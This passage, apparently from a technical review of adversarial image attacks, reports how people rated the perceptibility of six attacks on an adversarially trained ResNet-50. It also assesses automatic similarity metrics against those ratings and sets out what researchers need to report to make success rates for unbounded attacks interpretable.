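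| Attack | Success against the classifier | Real photographs | Attacked images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

All six attacks failed. Even for AdvPP, the gap between the ratings of real and attacked images was more than five times the permitted difference. This gap is a better guide than the rating of the attacked images alone, because participants in the AdvPP study also became less sure about the real photographs.

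Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the classifier is not associated with imperceptibility. Their figures suggest the stronger claim that more successful attacks are easier to notice. Of the six attacks, the one with the highest success rate was the easiest to notice and the one with the lowest was the hardest, but the order in between is mixed and six attacks is a small sample. A seventh attack, tested later, fits the pattern, with 3.6% success and a gap of 1.01. This is the usual trade-off between fooling rate and perturbation size, with human ratings used instead of a norm.

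The classifier was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, so the attacks had to make larger changes than an undefended network would require. The same methods might produce less noticeable changes against a weaker target. Participants did not say what the images showed. An image of a lizard with an unnatural red tint looks modified but still plainly shows a lizard, so the results refute claims that the changes are imperceptible without refuting claims that the classifier was wrong.

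Fazlija and colleagues also used the ratings to check 15 automatic image measures, including LPIPS and SSIM. For each attack, they calculated the rank correlation between each measure and people's ratings of the attacked images, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best measure reached 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, and no measure exceeded 0.17 for the other four attacks. Some of this weakness is noise, because NCF images averaged fewer than two ratings each. But AdvPP images averaged about ten, and the best correlation there was only 0.10. A low LPIPS distance is therefore weak evidence that people won't notice a change.

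Measures that compare whole sets of images looked even worse. By Fréchet distance, the type of measure behind FID, NCF was the most realistic attack and AdvPP the least, the reverse of the human result. This reversal may be partly an artefact of sample size, because Fréchet distances tend to be too high for small sets, and AdvPP had only 241 successful images while NCF had about 2,700.

### What a success rate needs when there is no norm

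Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images and people assign 900 of them to the intended class. The classifier mislabels 500 of the 1,000, including 420 of the 900. A paper could report the attack's success rate as 50%, the share of all images that fool the classifier, or as 84%, the share of those fooling images that people assign to the intended class. The most informative figure is 47%, the share of the 900 valid images that fool the classifier.

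A reader can work out all three rates only if the researchers report several other numbers:

- how many images the generator drew, and how many the researchers discarded before counting
- how many images people assigned to the intended class, with the number of raters per image and the voting rule
- how often the classifier mislabels valid images from the same generator when there is no attack

The third number is how many valid images the classifier mislabels without an attack. If it is 27 of 900, or 3%, the attack accounts for nearly all of the 47%, but if it is 300, the attack accounts for less than half.

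Attacks with no norm limit still need a substitute for perturbation size. If there is a reference image, researchers can report the distance to it, including the ordinary L-p norms, and say how they obtained the reference. If the image is generated from scratch, they can test whether people can distinguish it from real ones, and report the PGD budget that produces the same success rate on the same classifier. Song and colleagues supplied label votes, a comparison with real digits and matching PGD budgets. Their 87–89% on the certified networks is therefore easier to interpret than Adaptive GAN's 64.20%, although neither figure belongs on a curve of robustness against perturbation size.
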